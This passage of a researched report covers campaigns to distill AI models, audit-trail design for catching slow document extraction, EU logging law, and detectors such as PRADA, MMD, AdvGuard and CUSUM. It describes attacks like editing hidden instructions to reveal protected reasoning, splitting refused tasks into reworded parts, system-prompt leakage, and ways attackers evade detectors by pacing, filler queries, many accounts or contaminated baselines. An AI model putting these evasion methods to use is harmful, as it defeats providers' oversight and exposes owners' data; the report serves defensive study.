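China rejects the accusations. The US government first made them in April, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that campaigns were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also argued that the copied models' abilities may not hold up over time. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that, after the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce said the claims lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique.

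American companies and agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to fake accounts, evasion of regional restrictions and breaches of the terms of use, but outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust. In February, Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with "high confidence" from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with support from other companies that had seen the same operators. It did not publish the underlying records. Its September report explains in far more detail how the campaigns worked, but readers still cannot check which company controlled a given account.

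OpenAI has published less. It attributes a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but says it does not know whether all the activity was related, so the 15,000 suspicious users can't be taken as the size of Moonshot's campaign. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution. The company told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. Google Threat Intelligence Group named nobody, but it described extraction attempts by private companies and researchers all over the world, so a monitoring team should not look only for Chinese laboratories.

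Companies have a good reason to withhold such records, since operators could use them to avoid detection. The companies also have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses, and it used its February findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over the material used to train their models.

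The advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant a longer period. The discrepancy is a reason not to treat every detail as established, though it does not undermine the wider accusation.

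Even so, the campaigns were very likely real. Anthropic and OpenAI describe very similar methods of recovering protected reasoning in the same summer, and both name Moonshot. A provider can also observe the volumes and account networks directly. It is harder to tell who ultimately ordered or paid for the traffic, especially where several laboratories share a proxy service. A provider can block a group of accounts without knowing this, as long as it has good evidence that the group is extracting.

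### Private documents

All of these campaigns targeted a model's abilities, and none is a confirmed case of someone slowly extracting private documents from a company assistant. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that model extraction does not typically threaten ordinary users' confidentiality and that the risk falls mainly on developers and service providers. The relayed traffic contained confidential material because Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests to Anthropic.

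Anthropic's September report describes large thefts of company data. In one, criminals used Claude to help them break into computer systems and took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers. They did not piece the data together by questioning an assistant.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that slow document extraction is rare, because the companies publishing these reports sell models and look mainly for people who misuse or copy them. The drinks maker in the Alden example would have to trace the leak itself and would have little reason to disclose it. For now, the evidence on document extraction comes mostly from experiments. The reported campaigns are a poor guide to it, because their most recognisable features were repeated prompts and large networks of accounts, and a single curious employee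 could extract documents without either.

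## What must an audit trail record to make slow extraction visible?

The employee who asked about Alden used one account, while each account that OpenAI caught in July sent about two suspicious requests a day. To cover both cases, an audit trail must record details of the documents used for each answer and the people behind each account. Companies often store conversations in one system and payments and logins in others, so every record needs an account identifier shared across these systems.

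### The fields of the record

| Field | What a defender would miss without it |
|---|---|
| Account and organisation | Questions that one person spreads over several conversations, or one company over several accounts |
| Time | Accounts that take turns, or one account that runs day and night |
| Query, with everything sent alongside it | Distillation that repeats one instruction across many accounts |
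| Answer | Memorised text that the model recites when someone asks it to continue a story |
| Retrieved documents | A document store that leaks in paraphrase |
| Tool calls | Data that the assistant fetches from databases, files or websites while it works |
| Filter decisions | A forbidden task in parts, with each refused part reworded until the model answers |
| Conversation and model version | Protected reasoning carried into a new conversation, or many accounts moving to a new model together |
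| Network, payment and device | One campaign behind many apparently separate accounts |

The query field should hold the whole request, not only the user's latest message. Software that calls a model through an API also sends hidden instructions, tool descriptions and earlier messages, and Anthropic found that attackers commonly edit these to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

Answers matter most for memorised text, because a defender can tell recitation from invention only by comparing the answer with the book.

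For company documents, an audit trail needs to list the documents behind each answer as well as record the question and the answer. Wang and colleagues asked natural-sounding questions and got paraphrased answers, which a search for copied sentences would miss. A list of documents shows how much of the store one account has used, whatever the wording. In the Alden case, it would include the lease, the maintenance calendar, the equipment orders and the vacancies. The list should also include documents that the assistant consulted but didn't cite, and give each document's version, because an investigator may need to know what a document contained at the time.

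A log that omits blocked requests would lose some of the best evidence of slow extraction. Nearly all of the 5,210 requests used to extract one chapter from GPT-4.1 failed.

The conversation field would help detect the theft of protected reasoning. Anthropic could record which conversation first received each reference to Claude's stored reasoning. If a reference later appeared in a different conversation, the mismatch would be easy to find, although a developer resuming saved work might also cause one. According to Johnson, OpenAI has since fixed the bug that let users decrypt one conversation's reasoning in another.

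Some warning signs appear only when a defender combines fields in the audit trail. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* lists two from the September advisory: shared accounts that log in from several network addresses and kinds of software, and round-the-clock use without the pauses a person would take. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds frequent switching between models and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

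*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on logging requirements, says existing logs typically contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. These would be a good start for studying one account, but they leave out the payment and network evidence that connects several accounts.

### From a shared card to an operator

Linkage usually starts with a pair of accounts. Suppose that accounts A and B pay with the same card. They could belong to an extraction operator, but also to a couple or to two employees of a small firm. An investigator can combine this clue with others by multiplying odds:

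odds after the evidence = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a clue occurs when two accounts share an operator than when they don't. With invented numbers, the odds that two accounts picked at random share an operator might be 1 to 1,000,000. A shared card with a ratio of 100,000 raises the odds to 1 to 10. A shared login proxy with a ratio of 100 then raises them to 10 to 1, and matching hours of activity with a ratio of 20 raise them to 200 to 1.

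The multiplication works only if the clues are independent. A reseller may supply the card, the email address and the proxy as one package, in which case all three together provide little more evidence than any one of them. Common clues should also count for less than rare ones, so a network address that thousands of students share at a university should barely change the odds.

The investigator then extends the pair to a cluster. If B shares a device with C, and C logs in through the same rare proxy as D, all four accounts fall into one group, even though A and D share nothing directly. One bad link can join two innocent groups, so a careful investigator leaves out widely shared addresses and requires more than one kind of evidence at each step. The investigator can also check the content of the traffic. If the four accounts send the same kind of work and divide it evenly, a single program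 probably controls them.

None of this identifies the operator. To do that, the investigator needs to link the cluster to something outside it, such as the staff profiles that Anthropic matched to request metadata in the Moonshot case. A shared payment card can justify a closer look long before there is enough evidence for a public accusation.

Anthropic's September report includes a small example of linkage, from biology rather than extraction. Someone had used an account to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account had been created with a random email address shortly before use and was run through anonymising infrastructure in the United States. But the operator's logins led to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account turned out to be a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, only one of whom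 was behind the grant application. Together, the customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

The case is a good reason to record the network address of each login as well as each request, since the two may come through different routes. It also shows that an account can be too large a unit to monitor. If a provider added up everything that account sent, it would mix the interests of a dozen people and could miss one customer's slow extraction among the others' questions. The provider would have to separate the customers by what they wrote.

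Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. This makes sense when operators replace lost accounts within hours, but a wrong link can get a whole group of legitimate customers banned.

### What intermediaries remove

| Route to the model | What the provider's log shows | Who may hold the missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | The platform's customer, sometimes only as a code | The platform |
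| Reseller or aggregator | The reseller's account | The reseller |
| Relay run for extraction | A changing set of accounts | The operator of the relay |
| Stolen API key | A genuine customer | Possibly nobody but the thief |
| Residential proxy and virtual card | A home internet address and a new card | The proxy service and the card issuer |

When an attacker uses a stolen key, the audit trail is especially misleading because the account field is filled in but names the victim. A key is the password-like code that identifies a customer's software. In one of the break-ins that Anthropic describes, an attacker used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks. A provider that trusts long-standing customers more than new ones could overlook such traffic, so it should also compare an account's activity with that account's own past.

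According to SecureWorld, the advisory describes infrastructure that automatically removes identifying metadata and a central system that chooses among models and providers. The networks that Anthropic described in February spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms, so each company may see only a fraction of a campaign.

An honest intermediary could restore some of the evidence by labeling each request with a pseudonym, a code that stays the same for one user but doesn't identify them. The provider could then follow that user's requests over time. A relay built for extraction would invent a new code for every request, so pseudonyms would mostly help against dishonest customers of honest resellers.

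The obvious remedy is for companies to compare records, and some already share information. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers, and OpenAI passed information about the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum. But SecureWorld points out that competing laboratories have no established way to share as broadly as the agencies want, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would get.

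An intermediary can remove almost everything from a request except the text, which the model needs in order to answer. A provider that can't link accounts by payment or network therefore has to look for similarities in the questions.

### How far back the log must reach

A log can contain every field and still be too short. If an attacker sends r queries a day and the provider keeps each one for W days, the log never holds more than r × W of the N queries in the campaign. For N = 10,000, r = 50 and W = 30:

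duration = 10,000 ÷ 50 = 200 days

queries in the log = 50 × 30 = 1,500, or 15% of the total

To hold the whole campaign at once, the provider would have to keep queries for 200 days. Changing the pace changes the result considerably:

| Queries a day | Days to reach 10,000 | Most that a 30-day log holds | Most that a 180-day log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 300 (3%) | 1,800 (18%) |
| 50 | 200 | 1,500 (15%) | 9,000 (90%) |
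| 100 | 100 | 3,000 (30%) | 10,000 (all) |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 (all) | 10,000 (all) |

An attacker can outlast a short log by going slowly, but this is harder to combine with using many accounts, because together they finish sooner. Ten accounts that each send 50 queries a day send 10,000 queries in 20 days, so a 30-day log contains them all. The provider must then recognise that the ten accounts belong together. An attacker with plenty of time and many accounts can still exploit both short retention and weak linkage between accounts by sending very few queries a day from each one.

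A provider that holds only 15% of a campaign may have a better than 15% chance of detecting it. The 1,500 queries in the example would fill exactly one window of the detector by Liu and colleagues, and if a month of the account's questions already looks unusual, the provider doesn't need the other five and a half months. The older text matters more when each month looks ordinary and only the total is suspicious, or when the victim of a discovered extraction wants to know what the attacker obtained. The Alden questions took three weeks, so a 30-day log would have held all ten when the last one came in. If the plan reached a newspaper two months later, the log would no longer contain any of them.

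### What running totals can preserve

A provider can keep some of this information after it deletes the text, most simply by counting each account's queries. On day 200 of the example, the log has the text of 1,500 queries, but the count is 10,000. That total alone is weak evidence of extraction, since a loyal customer who asks 50 questions a day reaches it on the same date. Counts of refusals, questions on one subject or different documents consulted are more informative because they describe the kind of use.

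The last of these needs very little storage. For each account, the company can keep one bit per passage and set it to 1 when the account first draws on that passage. For a store of 1,000 passages, this takes 125 bytes per account. The attack by Di Maio and colleagues on a medical assistant obtained over half the store in the first 300 of its 4,305 attempts. At 50 attempts a day, those 300 would take six days and the whole run would take 87. A 30-day log would lose those first six days within about five weeks, but the bits would still show at the end of the run that the account had reached nearly every passage.

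A provider can similarly track the meaning of an account's queries by adding the embedding of each new query to a running sum and dividing by the number of queries. This gives the account's average subject without keeping any of the questions. But the average doesn't show how much the queries vary. If half are about medicine and half are about law, the average may resemble neither.

Once a provider has deleted the text of requests and kept just the totals, it can check only for patterns it had already decided to count. When Anthropic noticed the fixed prompt in Alibaba's requests, searching for earlier examples would have required the old text or at least a fingerprint of it, not just daily request counts. Neither a reviewer nor a customer disputing a ban can check from totals whether the questions were innocent. An operator who opens a new account also starts again from zero, unless the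 provider has linked the two accounts and adds their totals.

### Missing and altered entries

In the summer of 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's files, sometimes summarised a file without recording the access in the audit log. An investigator could not safely conclude from a missing record that nobody had opened the file. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found the problem by accident on 4 July while testing his company's product. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that it happened when Copilot's answer contained no link to the file. A user could also cause it deliberately.

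The reports differ slightly on what was missing. Korman describes an empty audit log, while heise's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says the event was recorded but details were missing. If the last two are right, an investigator could still see that an employee had used Copilot, but not which file it had read, which is the most important field for detecting slow document extraction.

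Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would be out on 17 August. It didn't assign the flaw a public vulnerability number, and on 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem a year earlier. Customers therefore can't treat a missing entry from that period as evidence that a file wasn't read, and many may not know this.

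The log apparently depended on how Copilot presented its answer. In a safer design, the retrieval software logs each document when it fetches it, before the model starts to write. The company can compare the assistant's log with the document store's access log, or regularly ask test questions that require known files and check that the right entries appear.

The audit trail must also record administrators' changes, because a new setting could let an assistant read more documents. Datadog Security Labs' *Copilot Studio logging gaps* found that some changes in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants, produced no log events, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Microsoft's *MC1169075* (2025), a notice to customers, announced that its audit product, Purview, would record by default when Copilot agents are deployed, updated or configured, starting in late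 October 2025. The notice concerns a different administrative tool, so it doesn't establish that Microsoft closed the gaps Datadog found. Testing whether an audit product logs these changes is therefore more reliable for buyers than checking its list of supported events.

Someone with access to a complete log may also alter it afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by chaining the entries together:

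hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and the bars mean the two are joined. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes. If anyone edits or removes an old entry, every later fingerprint stops matching the log. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company must regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone the administrator can't influence.

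The company can still delete old text when log entries are chained. Each entry can contain a fingerprint computed from the question and a random number, both stored elsewhere. If the company deletes both, the chain can still be verified, and the fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the question. But a tamper-evident log protects only what the software writes into it, so it would not have filled in Copilot's empty entries.

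### What European law will require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 applies the same minimum to logs controlled by deployers, the organisations that use a system.

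These duties have not started. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery.

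Six months is long enough to be useful, since the table above shows that a 180-day log would hold up to 9,000 of the 10,000 queries in the example, six times as many as a 30-day log. However, the law covers few of the systems that slow extraction targets. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The law therefore probably covers an assistant that screens job applicants but not one that answers staff questions about leases and bottling lines. A general-purpose model also doesn't become a high-risk system merely because a provider sells access to it.

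Even where the duties apply, they don't specify most of what the record must contain. Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks, monitor a product after its sale and supervise its operation. These risks are to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so a leak of patients' data could qualify more easily than a leak of a company's plans. The article names specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't explicitly require the text of queries or a list of retrieved documents, and it doesn't require anyone to link accounts.

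*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs don't meet the article's requirements for high-risk work shared by people and AI, because they don't record who delegated a task or whether anyone supervised it. Better records of delegation might also help detect slow extraction. When one assistant works for several employees, its log needs to record on whose behalf it opened each document. Otherwise, the company can't tell whether a hundred questions came from one person or from a hundred people asking one each.

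## Can anomaly detection catch slow extraction within one account?

Anomaly detectors can catch an account that does little except extraction, and in some experiments they did so after about 100 queries. They are much less reliable when the extractor also uses the account for ordinary work, and probably none of them would have flagged the ten questions about Alden. What a detector can find depends mostly on what it stores about the account's history, which ranges from a single count to hundreds of queries.

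### Counting queries

A volume limit needs only one counter per account, reset every hour or day. The campaigns of 2026 showed that no fixed limit separates extraction from heavy ordinary use. A provider can do somewhat better by comparing each account with its own past use.

Suppose an account sends an average of 40 queries a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual daily variation) of 10. A common rule flags any day more than three standard deviations above the average, here more than 70 queries. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, an honest user sets off a false alarm about once in 740 days. An extractor who adds ten queries a day to this account would pass 70 only about once in 44 days, and would have about 440 answers by then. The rule tests each day separately, so it doesn't take into account whether usage has been slightly high for 30 days in a row.

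### Measuring the distance between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the distances between an account's queries looked natural. It protected small image classifiers, which label pictures of handwritten digits or road signs. Attackers trying to copy such a model started with a few real pictures and generated many artificial variations, each a set step away from an earlier picture, so the distances between their queries bunched around a few values. The distances between ordinary pictures came closer to a bell curve.

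The PRADA detector measures the distance from each new query to the closest earlier query that came from the same account and received the same label. Once it has more than 100 of these distances, it discards extreme values and runs a Shapiro–Wilk test, which scores how well the rest fit a bell curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the account if the score falls below a threshold.

On the digit classifier, this method caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms. Detecting a third took 5,560 queries because that attack began with 5,000 random pictures. On the road-sign classifier, most detections came after 430 to 550 queries, but one attack went undetected until the researchers chose a stricter threshold. That threshold set off many false alarms for a simulated car. The car photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached, so its queries were not spaced like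 random pictures.

Juuti and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who knew the threshold would need three to ten times as many filler queries as attack queries to hide the pattern. The number could be higher, because they calculated suitable distances for the filler queries without producing the pictures. Spreading the queries over enough accounts would also defeat the detector.

PRADA's performance depended heavily on how attackers made their queries at the time. *D-ADD* (2025) found it insensitive to KnockoffNets, an attack that copies a model by sending it ordinary pictures from other collections. When Liu and colleagues applied the original method to text queries, it did no better than chance, flagging 49.0% of attackers' query streams and 51.6% of honest users' streams.

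*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) uses account histories to detect a different attack, in which the attacker alters a picture in tiny steps until the classifier mislabels it. This takes thousands of nearly identical queries. For every new picture, the detector computes the average distance to the 50 most similar pictures in the account's history and raises an alarm if that average is too small. Chen et al. set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger an alarm. The detector stores a compressed encoding of each picture instead of the picture itself, to save storage and protect privacy.

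Both attacks eventually succeeded, but one triggered 288 detections on average and the other 6,377. If the provider closes the account at each detection, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to fool the classifier once. Even when the pictures were disguised, the gradual attack triggered at least 100 detections on average. Counting the accounts an attacker needs is a useful way to judge a detector that cannot stop every attack. But according to Brown and colleagues, an adaptive attack called OARS later beat even a refined version of the method with adjustable thresholds.

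A test that flags queries for being too similar may also miss slow extraction. Someone copying a document store wants new material from every question, so their questions could easily be less similar than those of an ordinary employee, who returns to the same few projects every day. Liu and colleagues found that allowing four older detectors, including PRADA, to flag deviations in either direction raised their average detection rates by 23 to 44 percentage points.

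### Comparing a whole window with normal traffic

The detector by Liu and colleagues drops the question of how queries should be spaced and looks at the window as a whole. It compares the embeddings in the window, x₁ to x_m, with embeddings of past queries that the provider trusts, y₁ to y_n, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = [1 / m(m−1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n−1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

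The first two sums exclude pairs that match a query with itself. The function k measures the similarity between two embeddings, which is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula adds the average similarity within the window to the average similarity within the trusted traffic, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two.

If the window is another sample of normal traffic, its queries resemble the trusted queries as much as they resemble one another, and the result is close to zero. With invented numbers, that might be 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. An extractor's queries might have a similarity of 0.50 to one another but only 0.35 to the trusted queries. The result is then 0.50 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.10, even if no single query looks odd.

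The provider can set the threshold without examples of attacks. It draws two random batches of trusted queries, computes the discrepancy between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these discrepancies. To score a new window, the detector compares it with 20 different trusted batches and averages the results.

A threshold set this way flagged only 0.3% of honest windows, rather than the expected 5%. The averaging probably explains the gap, because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. With one comparison per window, the false-positive rate was 5.3%.

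The researchers tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attack and normal queries. The attack queries came from four published ways of copying a model's abilities or knowledge. Some were medical questions written for the purpose, some were reading-comprehension questions inside a fixed template, and the rest came from Wikipedia text. The normal queries were mostly ordinary inputs for the model under attack, such as film reviews or news items. For each pair, the team built windows of 1,500 queries containing different shares of attack queries, and repeated everything with three random seeds. They adapted six other detectors to use the same embeddings and the same trusted traffic:

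| Detector | What it measures | Honest windows flagged | Detected at 5% attack share | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Difference between the window and trusted traffic | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the centre of trusted traffic | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| DATE | How unusual each text looks to a trained model | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
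| SEAT | Share of query pairs that are very similar | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Pseudo-energy | Distance from clusters of trusted queries | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CAP | How widely the queries spread over subjects | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | Distances between neighbouring queries | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis did best at the lowest attack share, but it also flagged about one in seven benign windows. Lowering MMD's threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised its detection rate at a 5% attack share from 74.4% to 83.6% on five of the pairs, while its false positive rate rose from zero to 1.6%.

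Detection rates varied widely around the 59.0% average. At a 5% attack share, MMD caught every window of templated questions but only 4% of windows in two of the Wikipedia pairs. In both pairs, the normal queries were questions about Wikipedia passages, so attack and normal traffic covered similar topics. Wikipedia sentences sent to a classifier of film reviews were easier to detect. Extracting a company's documents by asking about its business is probably closer to the hard cases.

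### How much one account must send

Detection depends heavily on window size when the extractor mixes in ordinary work. On the same five pairs, cutting the window from 1,500 queries to 100 reduced detection from 74.4% to 1.2% at a 5% attack share, and from 93.6% to 4.8% at a 10% share. When attack queries made up at least half the window, detection stayed near 100% even with 100 queries. An account that sends ten queries a day, all for extraction, could therefore stand out after ten days. If only one in ten of its queries is for extraction, a 1,500-query window takes 150 days to fill and contains only 150 extraction queries.

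The detector may also perform worse than these rates suggest when each window holds one person's queries. The experiment drew its honest windows at random from a whole dataset, which resembles the mixed traffic of many users. A real customer has particular interests. A tax adviser's last 1,500 queries would differ sharply from a provider's general traffic, and the test might flag them for that alone. The 0.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many individual customers a provider would flag. Comparing the adviser with their own earlier queries, or with other tax advisers, should help, but the experiment didn't test either.

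Attackers can also adapt to avoid detection. In a test on a classifier of film reviews, Liu and colleagues let the attacker favour queries that kept the discrepancy low. The detection rate at a 5% attack share fell from 84% to 70%, but at 10% and above the detector still caught every window. Choosing queries this way also cut the stolen copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. The researchers tried only two such strategies on one task, and they expect an attacker who rewords queries or chooses from a larger pool could do better.

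A more serious problem arises if extraction is already under way when the provider collects its trusted traffic. The team mixed attack queries into that traffic and set the threshold again:

| Attack queries in the trusted traffic | Honest windows flagged | Detected at 5% attack share | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
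| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

If the reference data is 5% contaminated, the detector treats windows with 5% attack queries as normal and flags clean ones. An extractor who has been active for months could cause this unintentionally. The sudden flood of false alarms would alert the provider that something was wrong, but 1% contamination gives no such warning and still halves detection in the hardest case. To prevent contamination, the provider could build its reference from customers it has checked. It would still need to update the reference as honest use changes, and it could screen new data before adding it.

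### Following meaning from one question to the next

A discrepancy test ignores the order of queries and the links between them. Those links can be informative when an attacker keeps returning to one target, such as an assistant's hidden instructions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector built for this case. It takes only the user's queries as input, not the hidden instructions or the model's answers.

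AdvGuard begins with a classifier that scores each query by itself and blocks blatant requests for the instructions. It adds the remaining queries to a graph, a network of points and links. Each new query links to the most similar earlier query in the session if the two are similar enough. Ordinary questions mostly remain isolated or form small groups, while repeated attempts at the same target form a growing group. AdvGuard scores each group by adding up the similarities along its links:

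score of a group = Σ w

where w is the similarity of two linked queries. A group of 30 queries has 29 links, so with an average similarity of 0.7 it would score about 20. Grubbs' test, a standard check for outliers, then measures how many standard deviations the highest score lies above the average for all groups.

A high score alone doesn't prove extraction, because someone who rewrites the same letter 30 times also creates a large group. AdvGuard therefore passes the outliers to a small neural network that examines how the links are arranged. The network was trained on labelled examples of attacks and honest conversations. If it detects an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further queries in that session.

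Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four known attacks with ordinary queries, at a ratio of one to nine. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attack queries and flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. PromptGuard, a filter that judges each query alone, caught only about 35% of the queries from LeakAgent, an attack that learns from the model's replies. The researchers also tested AdvGuard with parts removed. In streams mixed with real conversations, the single-query classifier alone caught 69% of attack queries, and adding the graph raised this to 100%. On one collection of real chats, the neural network cut false positives from 6.7% of queries to 3.2%.

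AdvGuard also worked against attacks that could react to its refusals. Two adaptive attacks on four open models recovered the exact hidden instructions in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. The detector also recognised nearly all the activity from one attack that was left out of its training data. All of these attacks come from published software that probes the same target repeatedly, so the results may not apply to a patient person who asks varied questions.

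AdvGuard is better at catching fast attacks than slow ones. Its graph has no effect until a group contains 30 related queries, and Nayan and colleagues suggest clearing it periodically, for example every 24 hours. With daily clearing, an attacker who sends ten queries a day would never reach 30, so only the single-query classifier could catch them. Keeping the graph for a month would largely fix this, but it would also give groups of honest queries more time to grow. AdvGuard doesn't cover attackers who use several accounts. The researchers suggest that the approach could extend to model copying and other slow attacks. It would probably work better on attacks that rephrase one request than on those that seek new material each time.

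### Keeping the most suspicious questions

Splitting a forbidden task into parts leaves weaker links between requests, because the parts can concern quite different subjects. Splitting need not reduce the quality of the attacker's results. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, choosing each part based on the previous answers solved 64% of a small set of tasks, compared with 44% when the same strong model received each task whole.

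Brown and colleagues measured how well detectors recognise such parts. To make the test realistic, they compared these parts with parts of permitted questions on similar technical subjects, so a detector couldn't succeed just by flagging biology. They report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.00.

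Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, scored 0.60 on single parts. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76, compared with 0.89 for jailbreaks, which use one manipulative prompt to get around a model's refusals. To add context, the team first gave a classifier each user's most recent queries, up to about 100. An attacker could defeat this by asking enough harmless questions to push the incriminating ones out of that set.

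The researchers kept the most suspicious queries instead of the latest. The trained version of Llama Guard scores every query, and the system stores the 30 with the highest scores from a history of up to 400. A language model then assesses those 30 together to determine whether the user is pursuing something harmful. With Llama 3 70B in this second role, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single queries to 0.86 for users. With the smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so much of the benefit depends on the second model's ability to connect the queries. Stronger models are now available and might do better.

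Every version still performed worse when harmful queries were diluted with harmless ones. Suppose an account sends ten harmful parts among 390 harmless queries, and the store has 30 places. If each part looks more suspicious than 95% of the harmless queries, about 20 harmless queries rank above it, and all ten parts fit. At 90%, about 39 harmless queries rank above the parts, so none gets in. A longer history can also push the parts out, since with 3,900 harmless queries about 195 would rank above them even at 95%. To keep the harmful parts, the store would have to grow with the account's history or the scoring would have to improve.

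### Adding up weak evidence

A running total can also add up evidence that is too weak to act on by itself. Liu and colleagues mention combining evidence from several windows as something real systems could do, although they didn't test it. The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which engineers have used since the 1950s to notice when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment. For the account that averages 40 queries a day, it could work like this:

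Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 40 − 5)

Here xₜ is the number of queries on day t and Sₜ is the running sum. The extra 5 is an allowance for ordinary variation, so the sum tends to shrink while the account behaves normally. It can't go below zero, which stops a quiet month from cancelling out later extraction. The provider raises an alarm when the sum passes 50. Now suppose someone starts adding about ten queries a day for extraction:

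| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 52 | 43 | 58 | 47 | 38 | 55 | 61 | 49 | 53 |
| Running sum | 7 | 5 | 18 | 20 | 13 | 23 | 39 | 43 | 51 |

The alarm comes on day 9, although no day came near the limit of 70 in the simple rule. The sum needs more time if the extractor slows down. The next table gives average waiting times, assuming that daily counts follow a bell curve and don't depend on one another:

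| Extra queries a day | Days until the simple rule raises an alarm | Days until CUSUM does | Extraction queries sent before the CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 80 |
| 10 | 44 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 161 | 38 | 190 |
| 2 | 391 | about 200 | about 400 |
| None (honest user) | 741 | about 930 | none |

CUSUM detects extraction faster at every pace and raises fewer false alarms. An extractor who slows from ten answers a day to two still gets about four times as many before the alarm, but takes 20 times as long. The alarm at two a day is weak evidence of extraction, since an honest account would set one off every two and a half years. Lowering the allowance would catch the slow extractor sooner but cause more false alarms.

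The choice of what to add up matters more than the formula. Extraction and legitimate growth in use can both raise a query count, so suspicion scores, discrepancy scores or newly consulted documents would be better inputs. But these must differ on average between extraction and ordinary work, or adding up more of them only accumulates noise. A small error in the detector's baseline for an honest customer also accumulates.

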